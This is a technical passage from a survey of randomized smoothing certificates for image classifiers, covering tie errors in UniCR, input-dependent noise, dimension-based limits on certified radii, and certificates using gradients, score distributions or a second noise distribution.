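With uniform noise on a cube, the ratio is 1 where the old and shifted cubes overlap and 0 in the rest of the old cube. The probability that the ratio is at most t therefore jumps from 1 − O(v) to 1 at t = 1, where O(v) is the overlap. Setting t to the p_A quantile of the samples, as UniCR does, gives t = 1 and assigns the winning label the whole overlap instead of part of it. The label's share after the shift then appears to be O(v), so the search solves for an overlap of 1/2 whatever p_A is. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.6, the resulting l1 radius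 would be 0.866, five times the exact 0.173.

Hong and colleagues require a continuous density, which excludes uniform noise. But a density with a flat top and steep, continuous sides would cause almost the same error.

Laplace noise also has ties, even though it is continuous, but they do less harm. For a shift of one coordinate by 1, with σ = 0.5, the ratio equals its maximum, 16.9, on 3% of the noise. Its cumulative probability therefore jumps from 0.970 to 1, skipping 0.99, and the quantile rule gives a surviving share of 1 instead of the correct 0.831. Since both are above 1/2, the rule still correctly counts the shift as safe, and the search finds the right edge along the axis.

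The solution is to give the winning label only as many of the tied points as it needs, as in the four-region example from the first section. With t at the jump, write P₀ and P₁ for the probabilities of a likelihood ratio strictly below t under the unshifted and the shifted noise. Then

$$W(p_A, v) = P_1 + t\,(p_A - P_0).$$

For uniform noise, P₁ = 0, P₀ = 1 − O(v), and t = 1, so the formula gives the exact value, p_A − 1 + O(v).

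### Noise chosen for each image

UniCR's I-OPT mode has another problem that exact radii would not fix. Like UCAN, it chooses the noise for each input, so a system that receives an attacked image may not use the noise that the certificate assumes.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) recognised this problem in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, where they tuned the σ of Gaussian noise for each image. Hong and colleagues concede that certification with I-OPT "might be inaccurate" if someone has already perturbed the input, but argue that standard certificates also depend on the input, because p_A does. In standard smoothing, however, only the measured p_A changes between inputs. The smoothed classifier is the same function everywhere, so a certificate computed at x applies to that function's output at x + v.

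Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much σ may change before a certificate based on p_A becomes impossible. When σ differs between the two inputs, the worst base classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. If σ at the attacked input is too far below σ at x, the classifier can change its answer however small the perturbation is. At p_A = 0.99, this happens when the ratio of the two falls below the following values:

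| Dataset | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet | 0.995 |

The limits are strict because high-dimensional noise lies in a thin shell, about 27.7 from the image for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. A base classifier that returns the winning label only when the noise is longer than 26.9 would return it 99% of the time. Reducing σ by just over 3% brings the typical length below 26.9, and the label loses its majority even though the image hasn't changed. This classifier gives a limit of about 0.97, slightly stricter than the theorem's 0.961.

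There are three known ways to make input-dependent noise sound:

- **Remembering earlier inputs.** Alfarra and colleagues store every input with its label and certified region. A new input that falls inside a stored region gets the stored label, and the system shrinks regions that would otherwise conflict. In their experiments they never found a conflict, but natural test images are usually much further apart than the certified radii, whereas an attacker would deliberately submit a nearby one. Anderson and colleagues note that the answers also come to depend on the order in which inputs arrive.
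- **Letting σ vary slowly.** Súkeník and colleagues certify a σ that changes gradually with the input. To certify a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.999, no input within that distance may use less than 95.3% of the σ at x, and in practice the limit is stricter. Anderson and colleagues report that the method brought no notable improvement in certified accuracy.
- **Certifying the choice of σ.** *Dual Randomized Smoothing* proves that the ordinary certificate holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. It picks σ from a finite set and certifies that choice as well as the label. The prediction is then safe up to the smaller of the two radii.

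Tuning the noise also weakens the confidence guarantee. If someone tries 20 settings and reports the largest radius from the same samples, the chance that the selected confidence bound is false can rise from the stated 0.001 to as much as 0.02. Errors in estimating the likelihood ratio also bias the reported radius upward. If all 20 settings had a true radius of 1.163 and a standard error of 0.06, the largest estimate would be about 0.11 too high on average. Hong and colleagues don't describe drawing new samples for the selected noise, and their confidence analysis covers only one set of estimates.

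### Restoring the guarantee

For some norms, a theorem gives the worst direction, so there is no need to search over directions. With Laplace noise, the worst direction is a coordinate axis for l1 and the long diagonal for l-infinity, and one only has to find where the certified region ends along that line.

No such theorem is available for Laplace noise in l2, but a lower bound that holds in every direction can take its place. The KL certificate from the f-divergence framework gives an l2 radius of 0.635 in the example above. The certifiable region ends at about 0.83 along the diagonal, so the exact radius lies between 0.635 and 0.83. One can certify 0.635 and use the search to see how much a better proof might add.

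Sampling error requires one-sided confidence bounds. One batch of samples can be used to choose the shift and the threshold t, and a fresh batch to compute an upper bound on the share before the shift and a lower bound on the share after it. Because t is fixed before the fresh batch is drawn, the Clopper-Pearson bound from the standard procedure applies, and it is much tighter than an inequality that covers all thresholds at once. In the Gaussian example, 1,000 fresh samples would typically certify a radius of about 0.94 instead of 0.65.

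Finally, the noise must be the same for every input the certificate covers. UniCR's C-OPT mode meets this condition because it picks one noise distribution for the whole classifier, as long as the final certificates use samples that weren't used to pick it.

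## How dimension limits every method that uses one probability

More samples or a better proof can bring a certified radius closer to the exact Neyman-Pearson radius. For p above 2 this helps little, because the exact radius is small when the input has many coordinates. Cohen and colleagues suspected in their 2019 paper that other noises would give similarly natural guarantees for general lp balls. In 2020 several groups proved that, for p above 2, the radius still shrinks as the dimension grows when the noise is changed.

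### One classifier that every certificate must cover

A certificate based on p_A must hold for every base classifier with that p_A, so a single bad classifier is enough to limit the radius. Suppose the noise z is symmetric, meaning that z and −z are equally likely, and let σ² be the average variance of its d coordinates. Choose a sign w_i, +1 or −1, for each coordinate, and take the base classifier that looks only at

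$$X = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d w_i z_i$$

and returns the winning label when X is at most c. Averaged over all choices of signs, the variance of X is σ², so at least one choice gives a variance of σ² or less. With that choice, Chebyshev's inequality and the symmetry of X give a probability of at most σ²/(2c²) that X exceeds c. Setting c = σ/√(2(1 − p_A)) therefore gives the winning label a share of at least p_A.

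Now change each coordinate of the input by t in the direction of its sign, which adds t√d to X. Once t√d exceeds c, the label has at most half the votes. This perturbation has lp size t·d^(1/p), so

$$R_p \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p_A)}}\; d^{\,1/p-1/2}.$$

A classifier that depends only on the coordinate with the smallest variance gives the same limit without the power of d, and this limit is the smaller of the two when p is below 2.

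The Gaussian radii depend on d in exactly the same way, with Φ⁻¹(p_A) in place of 1/√(2(1 − p_A)). The ratio of the two limits how much any symmetric noise of equal variance can gain over the Gaussian at the same p_A, and it is the same for every norm:

| p_A | Largest possible gain, any norm | Best l1 gain from uniform or Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.4 times | 1.37 (uniform) |
| 0.75 | 2.1 times | 1.28 (uniform) |
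| 0.9 | 1.7 times | 1.08 (uniform) |
| 0.99 | 3.0 times | 1.19 (Laplace) |
| 0.999 | 7.2 times | 1.42 (Laplace) |

The middle column is only a ceiling, and there may be no noise that reaches it.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem for independent noise also gives explicit limits. For generalised normal noise, their limit is within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius. The classifier above gives an even tighter limit in high dimensions. If the noise in each coordinate is independent, with a fixed distribution of finite variance, X is nearly Gaussian, so the cut-off c approaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For p ≥ 2, the limit then becomes the Gaussian radius.

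### How much noise each coordinate needs

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) fix the radius and ask how large the noise must be, allowing any additive noise, symmetric or not. Let δ be the gap between the vote shares of the top two labels, which is 2p_A − 1 when there are only two labels. For every classifier with a gap above δ to keep its prediction under a shift v, the total variation distance between the original and shifted noise must be at most δ.

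The noise can hide a shift only if its spread in that direction is comparable to the length of the shift. An l-infinity ball of radius ε contains perturbations of l2 length ε√d, and it contains at least d/2 of them at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared spreads in these directions add up, so the total squared noise must be of order ε²d². For general p of 2 and above, the average squared noise per coordinate is at least

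$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d^{\,1-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}.$$

For p above 2, Blum and colleagues show that 99% of the coordinates must have noise of this order, so putting all the noise into a few pixels can't avoid the problem. If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the noise must also have heavy tails. They conclude that dividing a Gaussian l2 radius by √d is almost the best way to certify l-infinity.

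The constant 1/800 makes the bound of Blum and colleagues weak at realistic image sizes. With colour values from 0 to 1, certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 at p_A = 0.99 takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on ImageNet. Their bound requires only 0.009 and 0.06. With the classifier above, the minimums for symmetric noise are 0.25 and 1.7, so on ImageNet any symmetric noise needs a standard deviation larger than the colour range.

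### Wider families of noise

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture* (2021), limit the l2 radius for any continuous symmetric noise. Let ρ be the radius of the l2 ball that contains a share p_A/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷) of the noise. Then

$$R_2 < \frac{5\rho}{\sqrt d}.$$

The factor of 5 arises because little of a high-dimensional ball lies far from the centre in any given direction. Fewer than 5 in ten million of its points lie more than 5/√d of its radius from the centre in that direction. If a classifier changes its prediction across a flat boundary at that distance from x, one class therefore gets nearly all the votes at x, but it loses its majority once the input has moved the same distance towards the boundary.

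*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes this bound to mean that the l2 radius "diminishes with the expansion of d". That is true only if ρ stays fixed. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, ρ is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in every dimension. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the bound is 2.57 for CIFAR-10 and 2.51 for ImageNet, while the exact radius is 1.163 for both. Wu and colleagues set σ = 1/√d in their Gaussian experiment, so the radius shrinks because the noise does.

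For p above 2 the shrinkage is real. Wu and colleagues extend their bound to 5ρ/d^(1 − 1/p) for round noise. The following table compares the l-infinity limits at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, in colour levels out of 255:

| Result | Noise it covers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact Gaussian radius | Gaussian | 5.4 | 0.76 |
| limit of Wu and colleagues, using the Gaussian ρ | round | 11.8 | 1.7 |
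| limit from the classifier above | additive and symmetric | 16 | 2.3 |
| limit of Blum and colleagues | any additive | 451 | 64 |

The last limit exceeds the colour range on CIFAR-10, so it rules out nothing there. But all four radii fall by a factor of about seven between the datasets, because the number of colour values per image grows by a factor of 49.

*Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) starts from divergence-based certificates for any lp norm and also finds that the certified radius vanishes as p increases. But for Gaussian noise in a fixed dimension d, the radius never falls below r/√d, where r is the l2 radius, so it goes to zero only if d grows too.

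### The cotype theorem

Yang and colleagues prove a more general limit, which doesn't require the noise to be additive. Each input x can have its own distribution of noisy copies, q_x, chosen in any way. They call such a scheme useful, with parameters ε, s and ℓ, if it meets two conditions:

- If x and y are less than ε apart, any label with a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at x has a share of at least 1/2 at y, whatever the base classifier.
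- If x and y are at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares at x and y that differ by at least ℓ.

The second condition excludes schemes that are robust only because they add so much noise that inputs become indistinguishable. Inputs must remain distinguishable at distance 1, so ε is the certified radius as a fraction of that distance.

We can get from x to an input y at distance 1 in n steps, each shorter than ε. The robustness condition implies that no classifier's vote share changes by more than 2s in one step, so ℓ can't exceed 2sn. In every norm, ε is therefore at most a multiple of s/ℓ that doesn't grow with d. For p above 2, the cotype of the norm gives a limit that shrinks as d grows.

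Cotype describes how far vectors can cancel when one adds them with random signs. The constant C₂ of a norm is the smallest C for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_j \pm x_j\Big\| \;\ge\; \frac1C\Big(\sum_j \|x_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

holds for every finite list of vectors. Take the d vectors of length 1 along the coordinate axes. In the l2 norm, their sum always has length √d, so there is no shortfall. In the l-infinity norm the sum has length 1, because each vector changes a different coordinate, so C₂ is at least √d. In the lp norm the sum has length d^(1/p), which gives C₂ ≥ d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p above 2. For CIFAR-10 this is 7.4 for l4 and 55 for l-infinity, and for ImageNet it is 20 and 388.

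Vote shares don't allow this cancellation. If a classifier can detect a change to any single colour value, it can detect a simultaneous change to all of them more easily, although both changes have the same l-infinity size. The proof makes this precise in four steps:

1. Treat the scheme as a map from inputs to distributions, with total variation as the distance between distributions. Inputs less than ε apart then map to distributions at most 2s apart, and inputs at least 1 apart map to distributions at least ℓ apart.
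2. Total variation is half the integral of the absolute difference between two densities. Any distance of this form equals a squared distance in some Euclidean space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions. The scheme therefore gives a map into such a space, with √(2s) and √ℓ as the two distances.
3. This map controls only near and far pairs. Theorems that Andoni and colleagues published in 2018 turn it into a linear map that preserves all distances up to a factor of order (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/ε. Its target is a space with the l0.99 quasi-norm.
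4. A linear map carries sums to sums, so vectors that cancel in the original norm must also cancel in the target. But the l0.99 quasi-norm has a cotype constant that doesn't depend on the dimension. The map must therefore distort distances by a factor of at least order C₂.

Combining the last two steps gives, for a universal constant K,

$$\varepsilon \le K\Big(\frac{s}{\ell}\Big)^{1/4}\frac{1}{C_2}, \qquad\text{so for lp norms}\qquad \varepsilon \le O\big(\min(1,\; d^{\,1/p-1/2})\big).$$

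Leaving out the unknown constant, the l-infinity limit is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet. For p up to 2, the limit doesn't shrink as dimension grows. This fits the experiments of Yang and colleagues, who note that they could certify l1 radii of similar size on both datasets.

They add that Gaussian noise reaches this order for every p from 1 to infinity. This is easy to check for p of 2 and above, since inputs at lp distance 1 are at least 1 apart in l2, and a fixed σ leaves them distinguishable. For p below 2, the claim needs the extra assumption that the inputs one needs to distinguish are also far apart in l2. Without it, two inputs can be 1 apart in l1 and differ by only 1/d in each coordinate. Their l2 distance is then 1/√d, and Gaussian noise with a fixed σ makes them hard to distinguish in high dimensions. Under the literal definition, which does not include this assumption,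 uniform noise on a cube reaches the order for l1 but Gaussian noise does not.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers methods that choose noise separately for each image, as long as the certificate is valid for the whole system. It does not cover certificates that use information about the base classifier beyond p_A, such as those that choose the noise after inspecting the classifier.

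Yang and colleagues state the result for two classes and leave open whether a scheme designed for many classes could do better. The result still applies to current certificates, because they compare the top class with either one other class or all the other classes combined.

The range of p_A is a more serious restriction. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 162 times s, and ℓ can't exceed 1, so the proof applies directly only to radii certified at a p_A of at most about 0.506. The simpler argument with one bad classifier covers every p_A above 1/2, but only for additive noise.

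For l-infinity, the accuracy condition is also stricter than Yang and colleagues suggest. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 produces an image at l-infinity distance 1 from the original. A useful scheme must therefore leave this change detectable, although an image classifier doesn't need to detect it.

A CIFAR-10 image can be enlarged to 224 × 224 by turning each pixel into a block of 7 × 7 identical pixels. If Gaussian noise with σ = 3.5 is then added, averaging each block reduces the noise to σ = 0.5, so a network can recognise the enlarged image exactly as well as the original with σ = 0.5. The l-infinity radius at p_A = 0.99 is 5.4/255 for both images. Blum and colleagues' conclusion that the required noise "will eventually dominate the useful information" therefore doesn't hold when larger images only repeat information. Real photographs at higher resolution also contain finer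 detail, which this much noise would destroy.

### Why the CIFAR-10 gains don't contradict the limits

Zhang and colleagues reported that mixed-norm noise increased the l-infinity radius by about one third, at a single input dimension. The cotype theorem limits how the radius changes with dimension but allows any constant factor, so a result on one dataset can't contradict it. The gain is also below the explicit ceilings in the first table.

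Any real gain from this noise must come from a higher p_A, and none of the impossibility results limits how well a network can recognise noisy images. Testing the dimension limit would require training comparable networks at several image sizes and checking whether the gain grows with d. Zhang and colleagues did not get useful l-infinity results on ImageNet, so their work provides no evidence that it does.

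### Later work on these limits

*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) studies two families of noise that generalise the Gaussian. For one, it derives an exact l2 radius from p_A, and the formula for this radius converges to the ordinary Gaussian formula as d grows. For the other, it proves better constants, but only for certificates that also sample from a second noise distribution.

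Discarding noisy copies on which the network is unsure can raise the vote share, but in 2026 Khilji and colleagues proved that the share among the remaining copies can't certify a radius by itself. For any share between 1/2 and 1, they construct a filter for which an arbitrarily small perturbation changes the prediction. In one of their one-dimensional examples, with σ = 1, the winning label has 57.6% of the remaining votes. The Gaussian formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at a distance of 0.10.

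A valid certificate must also count the discarded copies. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and one label gets 90% of the rest, that label has 9% of all copies and its rivals have 1%. Khilji and colleagues' formula then gives a radius of 0.49σ, whereas the ordinary formula applied to the 90% gives 1.28σ. The larger radius is valid if the retained points form a convex set, which a confidence filter does not guarantee.

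### What better noise can add for each norm

For p ≤ 1, changing the noise can increase the radius by a constant factor, which is at most about 40% for uniform and Laplace noise over the range in the first table. For p ≥ 2, independent noise gains practically nothing in high dimensions.

A scheme that has to cover every norm gains more from improving the network. Raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same σ multiplies every Gaussian radius by 1.8, but this is still far too little for large l-infinity radii on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, an l-infinity radius of 8/255 is more than ten times the Gaussian radius, and no symmetric additive noise of equal variance can give more than three times the Gaussian radius.

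## Certificates that use more than one probability

A second measurement of the base classifier can rule out some of the unrealistic worst cases that a certificate based on p_A alone must cover. It adds a constraint to the minimization that defines W, which cannot lower the minimum or shrink the certified region.

### The gradient of the vote

Mohapatra and colleagues keep ordinary Gaussian noise and also measure how fast the winning label's vote share changes as the input moves. If π(x) is that share and c the winning label, its gradient is an average over noisy copies of the input:

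$$\nabla \pi(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,z\cdot \mathbf{1}\{f(x+z)=c\}\,\big].$$

Among classifiers with the same p_A, the standard worst case, which has a flat boundary, is also the one whose vote share π changes fastest. Its scaled gradient σ‖∇π‖₂ equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. A classifier with a smaller measured gradient therefore cannot have a flat boundary.

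To find the new worst case, take a shift of length rσ directly against the gradient, and let u be the noise component along the shift in units of σ. The likelihood ratio is exp(ru − r²/2). With p_A alone, the winning label gets the points where this ratio is below a constant. The gradient constraint replaces the constant with a straight line in u. An exponential curve lies below a straight line only between two crossing points, so the winning label now gets a slab, w₂ ≤ u ≤ w₁. Three equations determine the slab and the radius σr:

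$$\Phi(w_1)-\Phi(w_2)=p_A,\qquad \varphi(w_1)-\varphi(w_2)=\sigma\|\nabla\pi\|_2,\qquad \Phi(w_1-r)-\Phi(w_2-r)=\tfrac12.$$

(Mohapatra and colleagues print the second equation with the opposite sign, which would give the radius in the safest direction instead of the most dangerous one.)

For shifts in other directions, the worst boundary is a curve, and one solves similar equations numerically. The distance to the edge of the certified region depends only on the angle between the shift and the gradient. It is greatest along the gradient and smallest against it, so the region is no longer a ball. If the gradient reaches its maximum, the base classifier must have a flat boundary, and the region becomes the whole half-space on the safe side of that boundary.

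Because the region is convex, an l1 or l-infinity ball fits inside as soon as its corners do. The worst corner is the one that points most directly against the gradient:

| Norm | Worst direction | Gradient component along it |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | the single coordinate with the largest gradient | −‖∇π‖_∞ |
| l2 | directly against the gradient | −‖∇π‖₂ |
| l-infinity | every coordinate, each against its own gradient | −‖∇π‖₁/√d |

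The l1 radius also holds for p below 1, and the conversion formula extends the l2 radius to all other norms, so a single Gaussian scheme still covers every lp norm.

How much the gradient can add depends on p_A. The slab with zero gradient gives the largest l2 radius that any gradient measurement can produce. The same number is the smallest possible distance to the edge at right angles to the gradient, whatever the gradient's size:

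| p_A | Standard radius | Radius of the zero-gradient slab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 1.1 |

This explains why the gains differ by norm. In an image, the gradient usually spreads over many colour values, so a change to a single value is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The l1 radius therefore grows by roughly the ratio in the table or more. The l2 radius grows only if the gradient's norm is well below its maximum.

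Experiments on the networks of Cohen and colleagues are consistent with this. Mohapatra and colleagues report substantial gains for l1 changes and for l2 changes restricted to the red channel, but only marginal gains for general l2 changes. Uniform noise still certifies more images in l1, so they claim only the best joint performance across norms.

Estimating the whole gradient vector would take about 10 billion samples per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. The l1 and l2 radii need only two of its norms, ‖∇π‖_∞ and ‖∇π‖₂, which take far fewer samples to estimate. To estimate ‖∇π‖₂, one takes the dot product of gradient estimates from two separate batches, so that their independent errors cancel on average. The experiments used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet.

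Even so, the estimate is too coarse for confident predictions. With 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10, the published error bound for the squared scaled gradient is about 0.0011. The largest possible value is 0.078 at p_A = 0.8, where the measurement is informative, but only 0.0007 at p_A = 0.99, which is smaller than the error bound.

The potential gain is largest for l-infinity. A linear classifier that uses only one coordinate would get its true radius, which is √d times the radius converted from l2. But the formula requires ‖∇π‖₁, and the number of samples needed to estimate it grows in proportion to d. In practice, the l-infinity radius remains the l2 radius divided by √d. Mohapatra and colleagues obtained a small improvement on CIFAR-10 with 4 million samples per image.

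The guarantee is as strong as the standard one, provided the confidence bounds for the gradient share the allowed error rate. In principle, using more derivatives would remove the dimension limit. The vote share under Gaussian noise is an analytic function, so all its derivatives at x determine it everywhere, but nobody has a practical way to estimate them.

### The distribution of scores

The f-divergence framework of Dvijotham and colleagues has two versions. *CRFL* uses the information-limited version, which needs only vote shares. The full-information version uses the base classifier's scores on all the noisy copies.

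Suppose the base classifier gives the winning label a score s(z) between 0 and 1, and the smoothed classifier averages these scores. With the KL divergence, the lowest average score under any distribution within divergence ε of the noise is

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-s(z)/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The radius from these certificates depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on their mean. For example, suppose the score is 0.9 on 80% of the noise and 0.4 on the rest, which averages 0.8. An attack would have to raise the share of low scores from 20% to 80% to bring the average down to 0.5. That is a KL divergence of 0.83, which gives an l2 radius of 1.29σ with Gaussian noise. From the average alone, the KL certificate gives 0.67σ and the exact Neyman-Pearson bound gives 0.84σ.

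With hard labels, every score is 0 or 1, so the distribution of scores adds no information beyond p_A. The gain therefore requires a base classifier that outputs graded scores. The method works for any norm for which one can bound the divergence that a shift causes, and its guarantee is full if one uses a confidence bound for the estimated average. Yang and colleagues report that it is about 100 times slower than the version that uses only vote shares.

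### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures how often the base classifier returns the winning label under two noise distributions. The smoothed classifier still uses only the first distribution to choose its label, and the second only provides extra information for the certificate.

Let q be the density of the first noise and q̃ that of the second. The worst classifier gives the winning label to the points where

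$$q(z-v) < \lambda_1 q(z) + \lambda_2 \tilde q(z),$$

with the two multipliers chosen to match the two measured shares. In the main case, the second noise is the first one restricted to a ball of radius T around the image. The likelihood ratio then has one cut-off inside the ball and another outside. If the standard worst classifier happens to have the measured share inside the ball, the second measurement adds nothing, and any other share increases the radius.

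Both noise distributions are spherically symmetric, so the certified region is an l2 ball, and the conversion formula gives the radius in every other norm. Li and colleagues estimate each probability from 50,000 samples, with half the usual error rate for each estimate. They also bound the numerical error, so the guarantee is as strong as that of the standard certificate. Computing the certificate adds 3 to 11 seconds per image to the sampling time, which is about 200 seconds on ImageNet.

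"Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing" proves that the certified l2 radius can grow with the dimension d. If the base classifier makes no mistakes on noise shorter than about σ√d, the typical length of Gaussian noise, the certified l2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large d. This converts to an l-infinity radius of 0.02σ regardless of d, or 2.6/255 at σ = 0.5. At the same σ and p_A = 0.99, the standard Gaussian l-infinity radius is larger on CIFAR-10 (5.4/255) and smaller on ImageNet (0.76/255).

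The theorem needs centre-weighted noise from the family of Zhang and colleagues, with a much stronger weighting than they used. On CIFAR-10 the exponent of the extra factor is 3,060 instead of 500. At σ = 0.5 the typical length of the noise is still about 27, but the standard deviation of the length is 5.6, compared with 0.35 for Gaussian noise. In high dimensions, shifting noise of length ℓ by a distance ρ gives it a length of about √(ℓ² + ρ²). The label is safe as long as more than half of the shifted noise is shorter than T. Nearly all Gaussian noise already has a length close to T, which leaves little room for a shift. Centre-weighted noise is often clearly shorter, so this argument allows a shift of about 0.23σ√d in the CIFAR-10 setting.

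At σ = 0.5, a classifier can't meet the condition exactly for two ordinary images with different labels, such as a cat and a dog. T is then √d/2, and images with colour values between 0 and 1 are at most √d apart, so the balls around the two images overlap, and the classifier can't give the overlap both labels. It can still meet the condition approximately, because the overlap is a tiny part of each ball. Li and colleagues plot the accuracy of an ImageNet network against the length of the noise and find that many images come close to meeting the condition.

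But meeting the condition approximately is not enough for the certified radius to grow with √d. If all 50,000 samples from the ball get the winning label, the confidence bound still allows errors on 0.015% of the ball. A classifier that fails beyond a flat boundary 3.6σ away is consistent with that bound, so no radius above about 3.6σ can be certified in any dimension. For ImageNet-sized inputs, the theorem's radius of 0.02σ√d is 7.8σ, and certifying it would take more than 10¹⁵ samples. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sampling error also quickly suppresses the growth.

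What remains is a moderate gain at fixed dimension. They trained networks with the centre-weighted noise and compared the two certificates on 1,000 test images:

| Certified accuracy (%) at l2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SmoothMix training, p_A only | 53.3 | 34.2 | 13.9 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothMix training, two shares | 55.5 | 35.9 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, Consistency training, p_A only | 49.8 | 36.8 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
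| ImageNet, Consistency training, two shares | 52.4 | 39.3 | 22.6 | 10.4 |

SmoothMix and Consistency are methods for training smoothed classifiers. The second row of results corresponds to an l-infinity certified accuracy of 18.7% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the last row to at least 25.4% at 1/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is below the 25% that Zhang and colleagues measured with Gaussian noise.

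Li and colleagues concede that standard Gaussian noise with strong training and the ordinary certificate does as well or slightly better. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, provide a more direct comparison. They certified the same ImageNet networks with double sampling under several noises:

| Certified accuracy (%) on ImageNet at l2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
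|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre-weighted noise, exponent 2 | 48.5 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| centre-weighted noise, exponent 8 | 50.8 | 36.8 | 20.7 | 10.1 |
| ordinary Gaussian noise | 51.6 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 11.4 |

The exponent here is the power of the length in the exponential part of the density, and a larger exponent makes the noise more uniform in length. Shu and colleagues prove that smaller exponents are better for a classifier that meets the condition on mistakes. On real networks the order is reversed. Gaussian noise does best, even though the networks were trained with the noise in the first row. It certifies more images than the noise that makes the growth theorem work, which was meant to replace it. Shu and colleagues suspect that no other noise would do better with this method.

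### Smoothness of the base classifier

The standard worst classifier switches abruptly from one label to another. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by using a Lipschitz constant L to limit how fast the base classifier's score can change per unit of l2 distance. The score then needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from 1 to 0, so the worst classifier has a ramp of that width instead of a jump.

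The effect on the radius is easy to work out if L holds everywhere. Averaging a ramp over Gaussian noise gives the same result as averaging a jump over slightly wider noise, namely the Gaussian plus an independent uniform variable of width 1/L. The radius is the value that this sum stays below with probability p_A. (Here p_A is the average score.) The standard deviation of the sum is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{12L^2}}.$$

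Delattre and colleagues plot the example L = 4 and σ = 0.12, for which this is 0.140 and the radius grows by 16 to 18%. At σ = 0.5, the radius grows by only 1%, because the noise already smooths the classifier far more than the ramp does.

A tight proven bound on L is hard to get. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid upper bound, but for a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5 the product is about 10 billion, while a local search near the images finds a value of 19. For LiResNet, an architecture built to have a small constant, the product is 6 and the local search finds 4.8. A proven bound of 6 would raise the radius by about 8% at σ = 0.12 and leave it almost unchanged at larger σ.

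Delattre and colleagues use local estimates of the steepest slope in their experiments, and they describe the resulting certified accuracy as an approximation. The search can miss the steepest slope, just as a search for the worst direction can miss that direction, so these radii are not guarantees. The approximate certified accuracy is closer to LiResNet's accuracy under actual attacks, which suggests that the standard certificate is pessimistic partly because it allows for jumps. The theorem gives l2 radii, which are converted for other norms.

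The same paper has a second method that does give a full guarantee. It measures the runner-up's share p_B instead of replacing it with 1 − p_A, which gives the Gaussian radius

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The radius computed from the top two labels' probabilities can be positive even when p_A is below 1/2. If those probabilities are 0.45 and 0.2, the radius is 0.36σ, whereas the standard procedure abstains. The runner-up isn't known in advance, so a valid bound has to allow for every label, which on ImageNet would mean dividing the error rate by 1,000. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch of samples to merge unlikely labels, typically leaving three to five groups. This adds negligible computation.

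*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* also uses the network's internals, mainly to save time. It samples from an approximate distribution of scores instead of running the network on noisy images, which makes it up to 494 times faster on small devices. However, its confidence bound covers only the sampling error, not the error of its linear approximation of the network. That approximation is accurate for small noise but may not be at σ = 0.5.

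### Reducing the effective dimension

Another route to larger l-infinity radii is to let the classifier see fewer dimensions. Suppose it receives only the projection Ux of the image onto a k-dimensional subspace, where the rows of U are perpendicular and have length 1, and the Gaussian noise is added there. With r as the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the prediction is safe whenever ‖Uv‖₂ < r. Perturbations outside the subspace have no effect at all, so the certified region is unbounded. Its l-infinity radius is

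$$R_\infty = \frac{r}{\max_{s\in\{-1,1\}^d}\|Us\|_2},$$

which lies between r/√d and r/√k.

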